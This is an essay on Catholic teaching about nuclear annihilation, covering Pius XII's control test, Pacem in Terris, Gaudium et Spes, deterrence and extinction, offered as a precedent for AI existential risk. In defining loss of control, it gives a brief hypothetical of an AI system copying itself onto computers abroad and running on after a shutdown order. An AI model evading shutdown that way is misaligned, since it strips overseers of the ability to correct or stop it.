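# Catholic teaching on nuclear annihilation as a precedent for AI existential risk

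## Background: how Catholic teaching works and what existential risk means

Since 1954, the leaders of the Catholic Church have been working out how to judge technology that could destroy humanity, which for most of that time meant nuclear weapons. Pius XII ruled out weapons whose effects escape human control, and a Church council later condemned the destruction of whole cities. In the early 1980s, John Paul II and the bishops of the United States accepted nuclear deterrence temporarily and under certain conditions. In 2017, Pope Francis condemned even the possession of nuclear weapons. On 25 May 2026, his successor, Leo XIV, presented an encyclical (a formal teaching letter from a pope) on artificial intelligence. In his speech that day, he compared the need to "disarm" AI with the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament.

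How far a Catholic can rely on that comparison depends on the authority of the teaching behind it, which varies. Some of the teaching appears in documents with strong authority for Catholics, some in speeches, and some in a letter that allows for reasonable disagreement with parts of it.

### Who teaches, and with what weight

Catholics call the Church's teaching authority the Magisterium. The pope and the bishops in communion with him exercise it, but theologians and Catholic universities do not. The Holy See, meaning the pope and his central government, also signs treaties and speaks at the United Nations.

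Catholics regard the pope as infallible only under narrow conditions, which the Second Vatican Council, a worldwide assembly of bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, set out in *Lumen Gentium* (1964). A pope teaches infallibly when, as supreme teacher of the whole Church, he proclaims a doctrine of faith or morals "by a definitive act". The bishops can also teach infallibly together with him. No pope or council has done this on nuclear weapons or AI, so none of the statements in this history are infallible, and their authority varies considerably. The council gave three signs for judging that authority: the character of the document, how often the pope repeats the doctrine, and his manner of speaking.

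*Donum Veritatis* (1990), a Vatican instruction on the work of theologians, says that Catholics owe ordinary, non-definitive teaching "religious submission of will and intellect". This is less than the faith they owe to revealed truth, but much more than respectful attention. A theologian who cannot agree with a teaching should keep studying the question and raise any objections with Church authorities, not in the mass media.

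Council constitutions rank highest among the relevant documents, followed by encyclicals. *Gaudium et Spes* (1965) is the constitution that covers war, but it warns that its second part, which includes the chapter on war, contains some elements of permanent value and others of only passing value. A document from the pope's doctrinal office shares in his ordinary teaching when he expressly approves it. *Antiqua et Nova*, the note on AI that two Vatican offices published in 2025 with Francis's approval, has this authority.

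Papal speeches and messages usually carry less authority. The Catholic broadcaster EWTN puts them last in a list of seven kinds of papal document. A letter from the bishops of one country also ranks low, and a remark to a journalist ranks lower still. Interviews are hard to classify because the pope is speaking but not issuing a document. The theologian Richard Gaillardetz, in an essay on the Boston College website, recalled Benedict XVI's point that a pope may join a scholarly conversation without binding anyone to his views, and noted that some people have tried to extend this to interviews. Cusimano Love (2026), in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, gave the example that if Leo roots for the White Sox, Catholics don't have to.

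Suppose a pope tells reporters on a flight that AI will probably wipe out humanity. A Catholic engineer who thinks the forecast is wrong owes him little more than a respectful hearing. But if the same pope writes in an encyclical that nobody may build a machine that people cannot stop, that is a moral teaching, and the engineer cannot set it aside just because the opposite view seems more likely.

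Cusimano Love, a political scientist who advises the Holy See's mission to the United Nations, uses the ranking to dismiss the American bishops' letter of 1983, which defenders of nuclear deterrence often cite. She calls it "lower-level Catholic teaching, now outdated". She is right about the letter's form, but form matters less than she suggests, because the bishops were following John Paul II, who had accepted deterrence in a message to the United Nations the year before. Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons in a speech. Neither pope first gave his judgement in an encyclical, so a reader weighing the two judgements also has to consider repetition and manner of speaking.

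### The moral tools

Catholic teaching on war begins with a presumption against it and sets conditions for overriding that presumption. The Vatican's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of doctrine, lists four: the damage done by the aggressor must be lasting, grave and certain; every other means of stopping it must have proved impractical or ineffective; there must be serious prospects of success; and the use of arms must not produce evils worse than the one it removes. *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), by the American bishops' National Conference of Catholic Bishops, gives a longer list that includes competent authority and right intention, and adds rules for the conduct of the fighting.

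Under the principle of last resort, a state whose neighbour has seized a border town may not start bombing while a workable mediated offer of withdrawal remains open. Proportion means weighing the harm of fighting against the good it can achieve, throughout a war as well as at the start. During the Vietnam War, the American bishops concluded that the devastation had become too great to justify continuing. Discrimination, the bishops' term for the protection of civilians, forbids any direct attack on people such as schoolchildren, hospital patients and farmers. For some hard cases, such as a munitions factory in the heart of a city, the bishops admitted that "concise and definitive answers still appear to be wanting".

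In his encyclical, Leo XIV criticised just-war theory as outdated, and some news outlets reported that he had overturned it. In Cusimano Love's narrower reading, he rejects the use of the theory to excuse almost any war, keeps a strict exception for self-defence, and asks for more protection of civilians. If she is right, the theory's conditions survive as limits on force, which is their role in the nuclear documents.

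Double effect deals with acts that do good and harm at once. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, used the idea to defend killing in self-defence: the victim of an attack intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is a second effect outside that intention. A traditional version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* has four conditions:

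- The act in itself is good or at least neutral.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- There is a grave enough reason to permit the bad effect.

In the usual illustration, one bomber pilot kills civilians to break the enemy's will, and another bombs a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Even if both kill the same number of civilians, the principle forbids the first attack and may permit the second.

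The word "may" matters because double effect does not permit every unintended harm, though people often misread it that way. Government officials assured the American bishops that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such. But the bishops also learned that the American war plan included 60 military targets in Moscow alone, and officials agreed that a substantial exchange, even one limited to military targets, would kill almost as many people as a deliberate attack on cities. The bishops replied that strikes in such heavily populated areas could be disproportionate, and therefore wrong, even if nobody meant to kill civilians.

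Philosophers also raise the problem of closeness, which is that some harms are so closely tied to the chosen means that it is hard to see how anyone could intend the means without intending the harm. A nuclear attack on sixty targets in a single city is a fair test case, since it raises the question of whether an attacker could intend to destroy the targets without also intending to kill the city's residents.

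Prudential judgement applies a moral principle to disputed facts to reach a decision. Two Catholics can agree that no one may attack civilians and still disagree about whether a small nuclear strike on an advancing army would grow into a general nuclear war. The American bishops thought the risk of escalation too great and opposed any first use of nuclear weapons. They said such judgements were "not binding in conscience", though Catholics should give them serious attention. They said they had also come to accept deterrence "through our own prudential judgments", so a change in the facts could overturn that acceptance without any change in principle.

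The Vatican's doctrinal office conceded in 1990 that prudential documents of this kind "might not be free from all deficiencies", since bishops and their advisers have sometimes missed part of a complicated question. It also denied that the Church is habitually mistaken in such judgements. Catholic teaching on AI will rely heavily on prudential judgements, because so much of the argument concerns what the systems can do and will be able to do.

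### Deterrence, existential risk and loss of control

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to protect enough nuclear weapons from surprise attack that it could still devastate the other. As long as both succeeded, neither could gain by striking first. Deterrence became less stable whenever one side built weapons that looked able to destroy the other's retaliatory force, because the threatened side then had a reason to fire early. The moral difficulty is that each side hopes never to use its weapons, but the threat works only if the other side believes it would.

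An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Most disasters, even enormous ones, fall outside that definition. A war or plague that killed half of the people now alive would take about four billion lives and be the worst event in recorded history, but the survivors, roughly as many people as were alive in the mid-1970s, could have children and rebuild. Extinction would leave no survivors and prevent every later generation. The second half of the definition covers cases in which people survive but cannot recover, such as an irreversible collapse or a tyranny that no one could ever overthrow.

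Writers on nuclear war often shift from one of these to the other. Scientists convened by the Pontifical Academy of Sciences warned, in a declaration that the American bishops quoted, that nuclear weapons could "wipe out a large part of civilization" and "endanger its very survival". Humanity could survive the loss of a large part of civilization. Whether it could survive a full nuclear war is a separate factual question, and much of the moral language in the Church documents does not depend on the answer. For example, the council's condemnation of destroying entire cities applies even if the rest of the world survives.

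Loss of control occurs when people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system. For example, a company might discover that its system has copied itself onto computers in several countries, order a shutdown, and find that the copies keep running. The worry is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because a weak system that escaped its owners' control would probably be contained quickly and do little before then.

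Loss of control and existential catastrophe can each occur without the other. For example, presidents in full command of their forces could order a nuclear war. The word "control" also has two uses here. Pius XII was asking whether people could contain a weapon's effects once someone had used it. With AI, the question comes up earlier and concerns the behaviour of the system itself.

### Timeline

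- 1954: Pius XII, in an address to doctors, rejects the use of weapons whose effects pass beyond human control.
- 1963: John XXIII, in the encyclical *Pacem in Terris*, calls for a ban on nuclear weapons.
- 1965: The Second Vatican Council, in *Gaudium et Spes*, condemns the indiscriminate destruction of cities.
- 1982: John Paul II, in a message to the United Nations, accepts deterrence as a step toward disarmament.
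- 1983: The American bishops, in a pastoral letter, give deterrence a strictly conditional acceptance.
- 2017: Francis, in a speech at the Vatican, condemns the possession of nuclear weapons.
- 2025: Two Vatican offices publish *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence.
- 2026: Leo XIV signs *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, on 15 May, the date in the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), and presents it ten days later.

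Six of these eight entries concern nuclear weapons, which the Church judged more severely over the decades. Which features of these weapons led to that judgement, and does advanced AI share them?

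## Weapons whose effects escape human control

Two features of nuclear weapons did most to shape the Church's judgement of them. First, their effects may spread further than anyone can contain, and Pius XII based a rule on this in 1954. Second, an attack with them would probably destroy whole cities, which the Second Vatican Council condemned in 1965. These are separate objections. Both apply to dropping a large hydrogen bomb on a capital, but only one applies to some other attacks.

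### Pius XII's early warnings

Pius XII first raised the dangers of modern science with the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the scientists who advise the Holy See, in November 1941, during the Second World War. In his address, *To Plenary Session of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (Pius XII, 1941), he called science a "two edged sword" that could bring health or death, though he was not yet talking about atomic energy.

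In February 1943, Pius XII discussed nuclear chain reactions in a long lecture on the laws of nature, *Discourse to the Plenary Session of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (Pius XII, 1943). He drew on an article by the physicist Max Planck, a member of the academy. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, Pius explained, two or three more neutrons come loose, and each may split another atom. He repeated a calculation that a cubic metre of uranium oxide could release enough energy in under a hundredth of a second to lift a billion tons 27 kilometres. That is about 60 megatons of TNT, slightly more than the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. He said people had to keep this reaction from running as an explosion, or it might cause a catastrophe "for our whole planet". Enrico Fermi's team had secretly achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago less than three months earlier,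 which Pius presumably did not know.

In 1943 Pius XII was worried about an accident with a machine, but after Hiroshima his attention moved to war. *The Popes and the moral revolt against nuclear weapons* (Gisotti, 2019) quotes a February 1948 address in which he asked what misfortunes humanity should expect from a future conflict if it proved impossible to "arrest or curb" the use of new inventions.

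On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. Seven weeks later, in his Easter message, *Messaggio Urbi et Orbi di Sua Santità Pio XII*, Pius XII (1954) described weapons whose long-lived isotopes could pollute the air, the soil and even the oceans very far from the explosion. He spoke of uninhabitable land, mutations in germs, and uncertain effects on human beings and their descendants. He did not mention the test, but he quoted his own 1943 phrase about a catastrophe for the whole planet, this time as a warning about weapons.

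### The control test

On 30 September 1954 Pope Pius XII received about 450 doctors of the World Medical Association at Castel Gandolfo, his summer residence. Their programme included the position of doctors in atomic, biological and chemical warfare, then called A.B.C. warfare. In *Address of His Holiness Pius XII to Participants in the VIII Congress*, Pius XII (1954) told them that they had to ask whether anyone may use such weapons before they could say whether a doctor may help to develop them. He answered in five steps.

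1. Launching a war without just cause is a crime that deserves the severest national and international penalties. A just cause is an obvious and extremely serious injustice that a state cannot escape in any other way.
2. The question of whether A.B.C. warfare is lawful does not even arise unless a state needs it to defend itself under those conditions.
3. Even then, governments must do all they can to avoid it through international agreements, or else set limits narrow enough to keep its effects within the strict needs of defence.
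4. If using the weapon would spread the evil so far that people wholly lost control of it, using it is immoral.
5. The reason is that such an act would no longer be a defence against injustice. It would be the annihilation of all human life "within the radius of action", and nothing can justify that.

The fourth step is the control test, under which nobody may use a weapon whose effects pass beyond human control. Pius XII was concerned with harm that someone had already released. The French version, *Discours du Pape Pie XII à la VIIIe Assemblée de l'Association Médicale* (1954), uses the word *mal*, evil or harm, and the test concerns the extension of this harm. A general with perfect command of his bombers could drop the intended bomb on the intended spot and still fail the test because of where the wind carried the fallout. The examples in the Easter message fit this reading because they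 are all physical: isotopes in the sea, germs, and damage to children not yet born. Neither text deals with a soldier who disobeys orders or a war that escalates because the enemy retaliates.

Two details make the test hard to apply. The first is the word "wholly" (*entièrement* in French). Every weapon has some effects that its user cannot control, since even a rifle bullet may ricochet. Pius therefore needed a threshold, but he set it very high and gave no way of measuring it. The second is the phrase about the radius of action, because a radius is a limit. If a bomb kills everyone within five kilometres and nobody beyond, its effects are in one sense well under control, yet the result is still condemned under the fifth step. Pius seems to have had two evils in mind, harm that spreads without limit and the killing of everyone in a given place, and he treated them as one.

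He did not forbid nuclear weapons as such. He allowed that a state might have a just reason to wage A.B.C. war within limits. He left open whether the victim of such an attack could respond in kind, saying only that the answer would follow from the ordinary principles on war. In a note to the address he repeated what he had said in 1953, that every nation keeps the right to prepare its defence. But another note says that when a war would do more damage than the injustice it was meant to prevent, a nation may have a duty to "suffer injustice". This implies that a government with a just cause may have to accept defeat.

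Newspapers simplified the address. According to an agency report in Papers Past's *Pope's Warning On Atom Warfare*, the pope warned doctors to have nothing to do with developing these weapons. But the same report later quotes him as saying that one would prefer not to see a doctor doing such work.

### *Pacem in Terris*

Pius XII's successor, John XXIII, was pope when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962. For thirteen days the two governments were close to war. EBSCO's *Pacem in Terris by John XXIII* describes the pope as a correspondent between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. On 25 October he appealed to the world's leaders over Vatican Radio, warning that nobody could predict the consequences of such a war. Gisotti, writing for the Vatican's own news service, gives him some of the credit for the outcome. That claim is hard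 to test, and the bargain Kennedy and Khrushchev struck over missiles in Cuba and Turkey probably counted for more.

The crisis strengthened John's belief that the Church had to develop its teaching on war. Pietro Pavan, a priest and specialist in Catholic social teaching, drafted an encyclical. The pope, already gravely ill, read the 111 typed pages alone, "calmly and very minutely", according to the diary entry of 7 January 1963 in L'Osservatore Romano's *Peace is more than the absence of war* (2023). He signed the finished text in front of television cameras on 9 April, two days before its publication. He addressed it to all people of good will as well as Catholics, and much of its case for disarmament rests on reason, so that a reader without faith could follow it.

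In §112 of *Pacem in Terris*, John XXIII (1963) called for an end to the arms race and wrote, "Nuclear weapons must be banned." Pius XII had already asked for international agreements against atomic, biological and chemical war, but John made the demand more bluntly and in a more authoritative document. He was still calling for a treaty, under which states would reduce their stockpiles "all round and simultaneously" with an effective system of mutual control. He did not ask any government to give up its weapons alone, or say what a government should do while it waited for the others. His reasons in the surrounding paragraphs include the cost of armaments to poor countries, the fear people live in, the harm from nuclear tests, and the risk of accidental war.

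Within months, John's successor, Paul VI, said in *Alocución del Papa Pablo VI a los miembros de la Academia Pontifica* (1963) that he wanted to make John's wish for a prohibition his own. He also recalled Pius XII's warnings of 1943 and 1948.

### Whether war can still repair an injustice

The most disputed sentence in the encyclical is in §127. In the Vatican's English translation, John wrote that in an age which boasts of its atomic power, "it no longer makes sense" to regard war as a fit way to repair the violation of justice. Tornielli (2023), in *A timely but forgotten encyclical*, concludes that just war doctrine "was finished".

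How the passage reads on war depends a good deal on the translation. The American bishops' conference published its own version in 1963. The copy at Distant Reader has "contrary to reason" where the Vatican's English has "no longer makes sense", and in it war is no longer a suitable way "to restore rights which have been violated". Gisotti has "extraneous to reason" and, more broadly, denies that war can be "an instrument of justice". In the Italian text, which is just as broad but gentler in tone, it is "almost impossible" to think that war could serve as an instrument of justice in the atomic era.

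The Latin reads *alienum est a ratione, bellum iam aptum esse ad violata iura sarcienda*. "Contrary to reason" conveys the strength of the opening better than "no longer makes sense". *Sarcire* means to mend, so the final phrase is about repairing rights that someone has already violated. Older Catholic writers accepted several just causes for war: defence against an attack, recovery of what an enemy had taken, and punishment. On a narrow reading, John ruled out recovery and punishment but not defence. Under that reading, a country that lost a province ten years ago may not invade to get it back, but its soldiers may still resist an army crossing the border today.

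The narrow reading is better, because John did not discuss defence in that paragraph and the Council explicitly upheld a right of defence two and a half years later. But Tornielli is right that a theory which once justified many kinds of war now justifies very few.

### The case for a worldwide public authority

If states may no longer use war to settle their grievances, something else has to settle them. John begins his answer in §132 with the common good of the whole human family, meaning the conditions, including peace, that all people need to live well. He argued that diplomacy and treaties once seemed enough to secure this common good but no longer are, because the problems have become worldwide while governments remain legally equal, and none has the authority to settle a question for all. Because the moral order requires an effective public authority, he concluded in §137 that it demands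 one whose power and reach match the problems.

He said this authority must come from the consent of all nations, because one imposed by strong nations would serve their interests. It must also protect human rights and respect subsidiarity, the principle that a higher body should do only what lower ones cannot. He hoped that the United Nations might grow into the role.

The proposal depends on trust that governments lack. If they cannot agree to give up their missiles, they are unlikely to agree to create a body that could make them do so, and John had ruled out imposing one by force. An authority strong enough to disarm every state might also be too strong for anyone to remove if it became tyrannical, and a permanent world tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe. John's conditions lower that risk, but he did not explain who would enforce them.

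### The Council's condemnation

The Second Vatican Council was meeting in these same years. Its *Gaudium et spes* (1965) describes, near the start, changes triggered by man's intelligence that now "recoil upon him". The chapter on war (§79 to §82) deals with the worst of these changes.

The bishops first affirmed in §79 that governments may defend their people once they have exhausted every peaceful means, as long as the danger of war remains and no sufficiently powerful international authority exists. *Catholic Pacifism*, a study of the constitution, therefore finds no general ban on force in the Council's teaching. The bishops also asked for humane treatment of conscientious objectors and denied that blind obedience excuses those who carry out criminal orders.

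In §80 the bishops turned to modern weapons, which can cause destruction far beyond the limits of legitimate defence. If the great powers used their arsenals to the full, each side would almost totally slaughter the other. The bishops wrote that this obliges people to evaluate war "with an entirely new attitude". The phrase is famous and rather vague. They seem to have meant that nobody can judge a modern war by its cause without first asking what its weapons would do. They cannot have meant that every war is now wrong, since they had just upheld defence.

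The Council then condemned any act of war that aims indiscriminately at the destruction of entire cities, or of extensive areas with their population, as "a crime against God and man himself". *JustSouth Quarterly* (2017) quotes the condemnation in full. The Council avoided condemnations almost everywhere else. This one does not mention nuclear weapons, and its wording also covers the fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945, which killed about 100,000 people with ordinary incendiary bombs.

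The scope of the condemnation depends on how its verb is read. English versions use "aimed" or "directed", which suggests the attacker's purpose, but the Latin *tendit* can also mean that the act tends toward the result, whatever the attacker intends. A government can escape the condemnation by listing military targets inside a city, as American planners did with sixty in Moscow, only if the test is the attacker's purpose rather than the natural tendency of the act.

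### The objections in the debate

The wording came out of an argument over the control test. The draft before the Council in November 1964 condemned the use of weapons, especially nuclear ones, whose effects are greater than anyone can imagine and which people therefore cannot reasonably regulate. Philip Hannan, an auxiliary bishop of Washington and former paratroop chaplain, replied that this was factually wrong because some nuclear weapons were small and soldiers could calculate their effects quite precisely. Archbishop George Beck of Liverpool added that even a very powerful weapon might have a legitimate target, such as a missile in outer space. Others wanted a broader condemnation. Maximos IV, the Melkite patriarch, asked the Council to clearly condemn all nuclear, chemical and bacteriological war.

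Hannan and Beck had found a real weakness, because a rule based on uncontrollable effects applies less as engineers make those effects more controllable. The final text avoids this problem by condemning a kind of act instead of a kind of weapon. The bishops still drew on Pius XII, adopting the popes' earlier condemnations of total war and citing his 1954 address to doctors in a footnote. This gives the address more weight than it would have alone, though the bishops did not restate its test.

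Hannan still objected to the chapter in December 1965. He and nine other prelates, including Cardinal Francis Spellman of New York, circulated a letter urging a vote against it. They argued that it condemned the possession of nuclear weapons and ignored how deterrence had protected free countries. The bishops responsible for the text denied this. The chapter passed by 1,710 votes to 483, a large minority by the Council's standards.

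In §81 the bishops rejected the arms race as a route to peace. They argued that it uses money that could relieve poverty and aggravates the causes of war instead of removing them. In the English translation at IntraText, they called the race "an utterly treacherous trap for humanity". The Latin word for "trap", *plaga*, can mean a hunter's net but more often means a wound or a plague, and other translators use "curse". "Trap" still suits the argument well, because each government arms in response to its rival and none can stop alone without feeling exposed.

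*Gaudium et spes EN 82* adopts John XXIII's solution. It says people have a duty to "strain every muscle" for the day when nations can outlaw all war by common consent, which requires a universal public authority. The right of defence in §79 is therefore partly provisional, because the bishops tied it to the absence of such an authority.

### Three cases

The difference between the control test and the condemnation of indiscriminate destruction is clearest in specific attacks. Suppose in each case that the attacker is defending itself against a grave injustice and has tried everything else.

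| Attack | Control test | Condemnation of indiscriminate destruction |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear bomb on a city | Depends on the bomb and the height of the explosion | Wrong |
| A small nuclear weapon against a fleet far out at sea | Probably passes, less surely if it explodes underwater | Does not apply |
| A contagious engineered pathogen against an army | Wrong | Probably does not apply |

The Hiroshima bomb exploded about 600 metres up, too high for the fireball to touch the ground, so it left far less fallout than a ground explosion would have. It killed perhaps 140,000 people by the end of 1945, but more than half of the city's people survived, so it did not annihilate all human life within its radius. Physicists could have estimated the area of blast and fire beforehand, and a determined defender of the attack could say that the harm did not wholly escape control. Pius XII would surely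 have rejected that defence, but he would have needed his other principles to do so. The Council's words condemn the attack directly, though President Truman's description of Hiroshima as "a military base" shows why the meaning of *tendit* is important. A fifteen-megaton bomb exploding at ground level would fail the control test as well as the Council's, because its fallout would drift over thousands of square kilometres.

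Hannan's objection is strongest for nuclear weapons used at sea. The Council's condemnation does not apply there, because warships are not a city and their crews are fighters. Whether such a use passes the control test depends on the details. A one-kiloton explosion high above open water would leave little contamination behind. An underwater explosion throws up radioactive spray, and after the American underwater test at Bikini in July 1946, the navy could not clean most of the target ships and eventually sank them. Pius XII included the oceans in his Easter warning, but a single small weapon would hardly meet his standard of harm that people wholly fail to control.

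Most people who oppose such an attack are probably thinking of how the enemy would respond. The American bishops gave this reason in 1983 for opposing any first use. It is a serious reason, but it rests on a forecast of human decisions. Including it would stretch Pius XII's idea of control, because a nuclear war spreads only if somebody gives another order, while fallout spreads whatever anybody decides.

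The pathogen case gives the opposite results to the city case. A state might vaccinate its own people and then release a contagious virus in an enemy barracks. The virus would copy itself, mutate, and spread beyond the barracks, and nobody could recall it, so it fails the control test more clearly than most nuclear weapons do. But the attacker has aimed at soldiers, and the virus may never destroy a city in the Council's sense. If it infected half a billion people and killed one in fifty, ten million would die, though every city would still be standing with most of its inhabitants alive. The Vatican's Catechism lists biological weapons among those that give their owners the chance to commit the crime the Council condemned, but it still defines that crime as the destruction of whole cities or vast areas. A Catholic would condemn this attack by appealing to Pius XII, or to the older rules on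 proportion and the protection of civilians.

Unlike some biological weapons, anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so an attacker could confine it to a small area, but it can persist there for decades. British scientists tested it on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942, and the island stayed closed until 1990. Pius XII did not say whether such lasting but local harm has escaped human control.

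If the contagious virus leaked from the laboratory before anyone had decided to use it, neither the Council's words nor Pius XII's rule would apply, because the first covers acts of war and the second concerns the use of weapons. The closest precedent is Pius XII's 1943 lecture, where the danger was a reaction that scientists might start and then fail to slow down.

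## Human extinction as a moral and theological question

A nuclear bomb on a city, or a virus that kills ten million people, leaves most of humanity alive. A war that killed everyone would also end the human race, and it is not obvious what extinction adds morally to the deaths themselves. There are four possible answers in Catholic thought.

The simplest account of why human extinction would be wrong is that it would kill innocent people, about 8.3 billion of them at present, and that extinction itself adds nothing to that wrong. Another is that God entrusted the earth to human beings, who would have wrecked something that was never theirs. The wrong might also lie in the loss of all later generations, or in refusing a task, since in Genesis God tells the first people to be fruitful, fill the earth and govern it.

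A peaceful extinction helps to separate these answers. Suppose everyone alive freely agreed to have no more children, and the last people died in comfort about 110 years from now. The objection to killing would not apply, because nobody would be killed. The idea of a trust, at least in its simple form, would hardly apply either, because most other species would do better without us. If such an extinction is still wrong, the reason must be the missing generations or the abandoned task.

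Francis touched on human extinction in *General Audience* (2022), a talk about Noah's Flood given three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He observed that total destruction might even have "a paradoxical twist of mercy", because with no humans left there would be no more victims. He asked whether people should believe recent theories that treat the human species as harmful to life on the planet, and he clearly meant that they should not. But he replied more with an example than an argument, saying that Noah does not preach or complain but looks after the future of a generation in danger.

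### What the popes and bishops wrote

In §15 of his first encyclical, *Redemptor Hominis* (1979), John Paul II wrote that people are afraid that what they make, and especially what contains most of their genius, may turn against them and become the means of an "unimaginable self-destruction". He said the Creator wanted man to be the master and guardian of nature, not its heedless "exploiter" and "destroyer". In §16 he explained that mastery means putting ethics before technology, persons before things, and spirit before matter. God gave this mastery as a task, so people who become slaves of their own products have failed at it.

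This connects the trust to the task, though John Paul was writing about pollution, consumerism and hunger as well as extinction, and he described a fear without estimating the danger. When he turned to armaments at the end of §16, he invoked the commandment against killing: "Do not kill! Do not prepare destruction and extermination for men!"

John Paul II was more direct in Hiroshima on 25 February 1981, when he asked in his *Appeal for Peace at Hiroshima*, delivered at the Peace Memorial, whether the destruction of humanity was not now "a real possibility". The same day, in *Address of His Holiness John Paul II to Scientists and Representatives* (1981), he said that nuclear weapons, if used again, would probably destroy "the human family, its members and all the achievements of civilization". He listed the family separately from its members, which is about as close as he came to saying that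 the species matters in addition to the individuals in it.

John Paul II said in Hiroshima that people had once been able to destroy a village, a town, a region or even a country, but now threatened the whole planet. He concluded that humanity could survive only through "a conscious choice and through a deliberate policy". For most of history, nobody had to decide that the human race should continue, because enough people always survived wars and plagues. John Paul thought that after 1945 governments had to ensure its survival deliberately. He did not explain why the survival of the species is good, presumably because he thought his audience there already understood.

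The US National Conference of Catholic Bishops borrowed his comparison two years later and took it further. In §331 of their letter, the bishops wrote that theirs was the first generation since Genesis with "the power to virtually destroy God's creation". The summary printed with the letter mentions only a power "to threaten the created order". This milder wording is easier to defend, because the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs released thousands of times more energy than all the nuclear weapons of 1983, and life recovered. If the stronger claim is true, it is because human beings are the part of creation whose loss would matter most.

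The bishops gave a theological reason for their alarm in §123. They wrote that every sin sets a creature against the creator, and that nuclear war would do this in the most graphic way by threatening what God made. Crisis Magazine's *The Morality of Deterrence* objected that this account of sin leaves out intention, which the bishops elsewhere treat as important. The essay also cited the early martyrs, who accepted death freely, as a reason to doubt that the created order consists only of physical life. The point about intention is fair, since an asteroid could destroy the same things without anyone having sinned.

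The fullest Catholic treatment of future generations is in *Laudato Si'* (Francis, 2015), a document about the environment. Francis argued that the common good includes people not yet born, because the world "also belongs to those who will follow us". He quoted the Portuguese bishops, who described the environment as on loan to each generation, which must pass it on to the next. He called this duty a matter of justice, not an optional kindness, and said that people could no longer meet predictions of doom with "irony or disdain".

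In these paragraphs (§§159–162), Francis is concerned with the people who will live among the debris we leave, rather than with extinction. He asks his readers to think of their accountability to those who will have to endure the consequences, but after an extinction there would be no one to endure them. A duty to leave later people a decent world does not obviously include a duty to make sure that there are later people. Catholic doctrine makes it harder to derive the second duty from the first. The Church rejects the idea that souls exist before their bodies, so extinction would not leave out anyone already waiting to be born.

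Two phrases in *Laudato Si'* go further. The encyclical describes the environment as a loan that each generation must hand on to the next, so a generation that left no successors would default on it. Francis also wrote that concern for future generations is no longer enough, and that "what is at stake is our own dignity". Part of the wrong then lies in what we would become by failing, which is closer to the idea of a task than to a count of lost lives.

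### Whether providence rules it out

Some believers think God would never let humanity destroy itself. Twelve days after the bombing of Hiroshima, an editorial in America (1945), a Jesuit magazine in New York, opened with the claim that "it is not given to man to destroy mankind." The editors wrote that God had created the human race and that his providence would decide when its time on earth was over. The argument runs roughly as follows.

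1. God created the human race for a purpose and governs history toward it.
2. Nothing happens unless God causes it or permits it.
3. If human beings destroyed themselves, God's purpose for them would fail.
4. God does not let his purposes fail.
5. Therefore human beings will not destroy themselves.

The editors still called for precautions. Later in the same editorial, they told American Catholics to put all their energy into making the United Nations Charter work. They also wrote of a "frightful menace for all human existence on this planet", which is hard to reconcile with their opening.

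A Catholic can hardly deny the premises about God's government of the world, but the third premise is doubtful. In Catholic teaching the purpose of human life is union with God, which the dead can still reach, so the end of life on earth would not necessarily defeat that purpose. The Catechism describes the killing of Christ as the greatest moral evil ever committed, and teaches that God permitted it and drew the greatest of goods from it. Someone who believes this has little basis for saying which evils God would never permit.

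The usual Catholic reply, found in the Catechism, is that God permits moral evil because he respects the freedom of his creatures. The American bishops applied this to nuclear weapons at the end of their letter, writing that Christ, respecting our freedom, "does not solve our problems but sustains us" as we take responsibility for creation.

When John Paul II said in the Hiroshima appeal that "humanity is not destined to self-destruction," he was denying that our destruction is fated, though the sentence quoted alone could be read as a promise that we will survive. He had just said that war is not inevitable and that people are free to choose what is right. Four years later, in a broadcast for the anniversary of the bombings, *Radiomessage of Pope John Paul II to the People of Japan* (1985), he said of the tragedy of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that such a destiny "can and must be avoided", which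 would make little sense if it could not happen.

Even someone who firmly believes the argument's conclusion would have no excuse for carelessness. In Acts 27, an angel promises Paul that nobody on his storm-battered ship will die. When the sailors try to escape in the lifeboat, Paul warns the soldiers that they cannot be saved unless the sailors stay on board. He trusts the promise completely but still thinks its fulfillment depends on what people do.

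Christians do not entirely agree about how far trust in God should reduce caution. The philosopher Stefan Riedener, whose argument about extinction comes below, reports that his colleague Dominic Roser thinks Christianity warrants giving up some control. Riedener finds this position unstable. Nobody thinks Christian drivers may check their brakes half as often as atheists, and he cannot see why God's care would justify a little negligence but not a lot. He may be dismissing the idea too quickly, since trust in God could reasonably change how anxious people feel without changing the precautions they take.

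### What doctrine says about the end of history

Catholics profess in the creed that Christ will return to judge the living and the dead. The Catechism adds that the Church will first pass through a final trial, and that God's kingdom will come through his victory over evil, not through steady human progress. So Catholics expect history to end and do not count on progress to make the future safe.

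Catholic doctrine does not cover most of the questions a risk analyst would ask. The Second Vatican Council stated in *Gaudium et Spes* that we do not know when the end will come or how God will transform the universe. The Church has not taught that a minimum number of people will survive until then, or that civilization will. Some Protestant preachers have identified nuclear war with the last battle in the Book of Revelation, but Catholic leaders have not.

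The Council taught that the mission Christ gave his apostles will last until the end of the world, but this does not rule out an end that human beings cause. Because a mission needs people to carry it out, the doctrine gives Catholics some reason to deny that the earth could remain without people for a million years while history continued. But it does not say when the end will come, and it would still be true if Christ returned within an hour of the last missiles falling.

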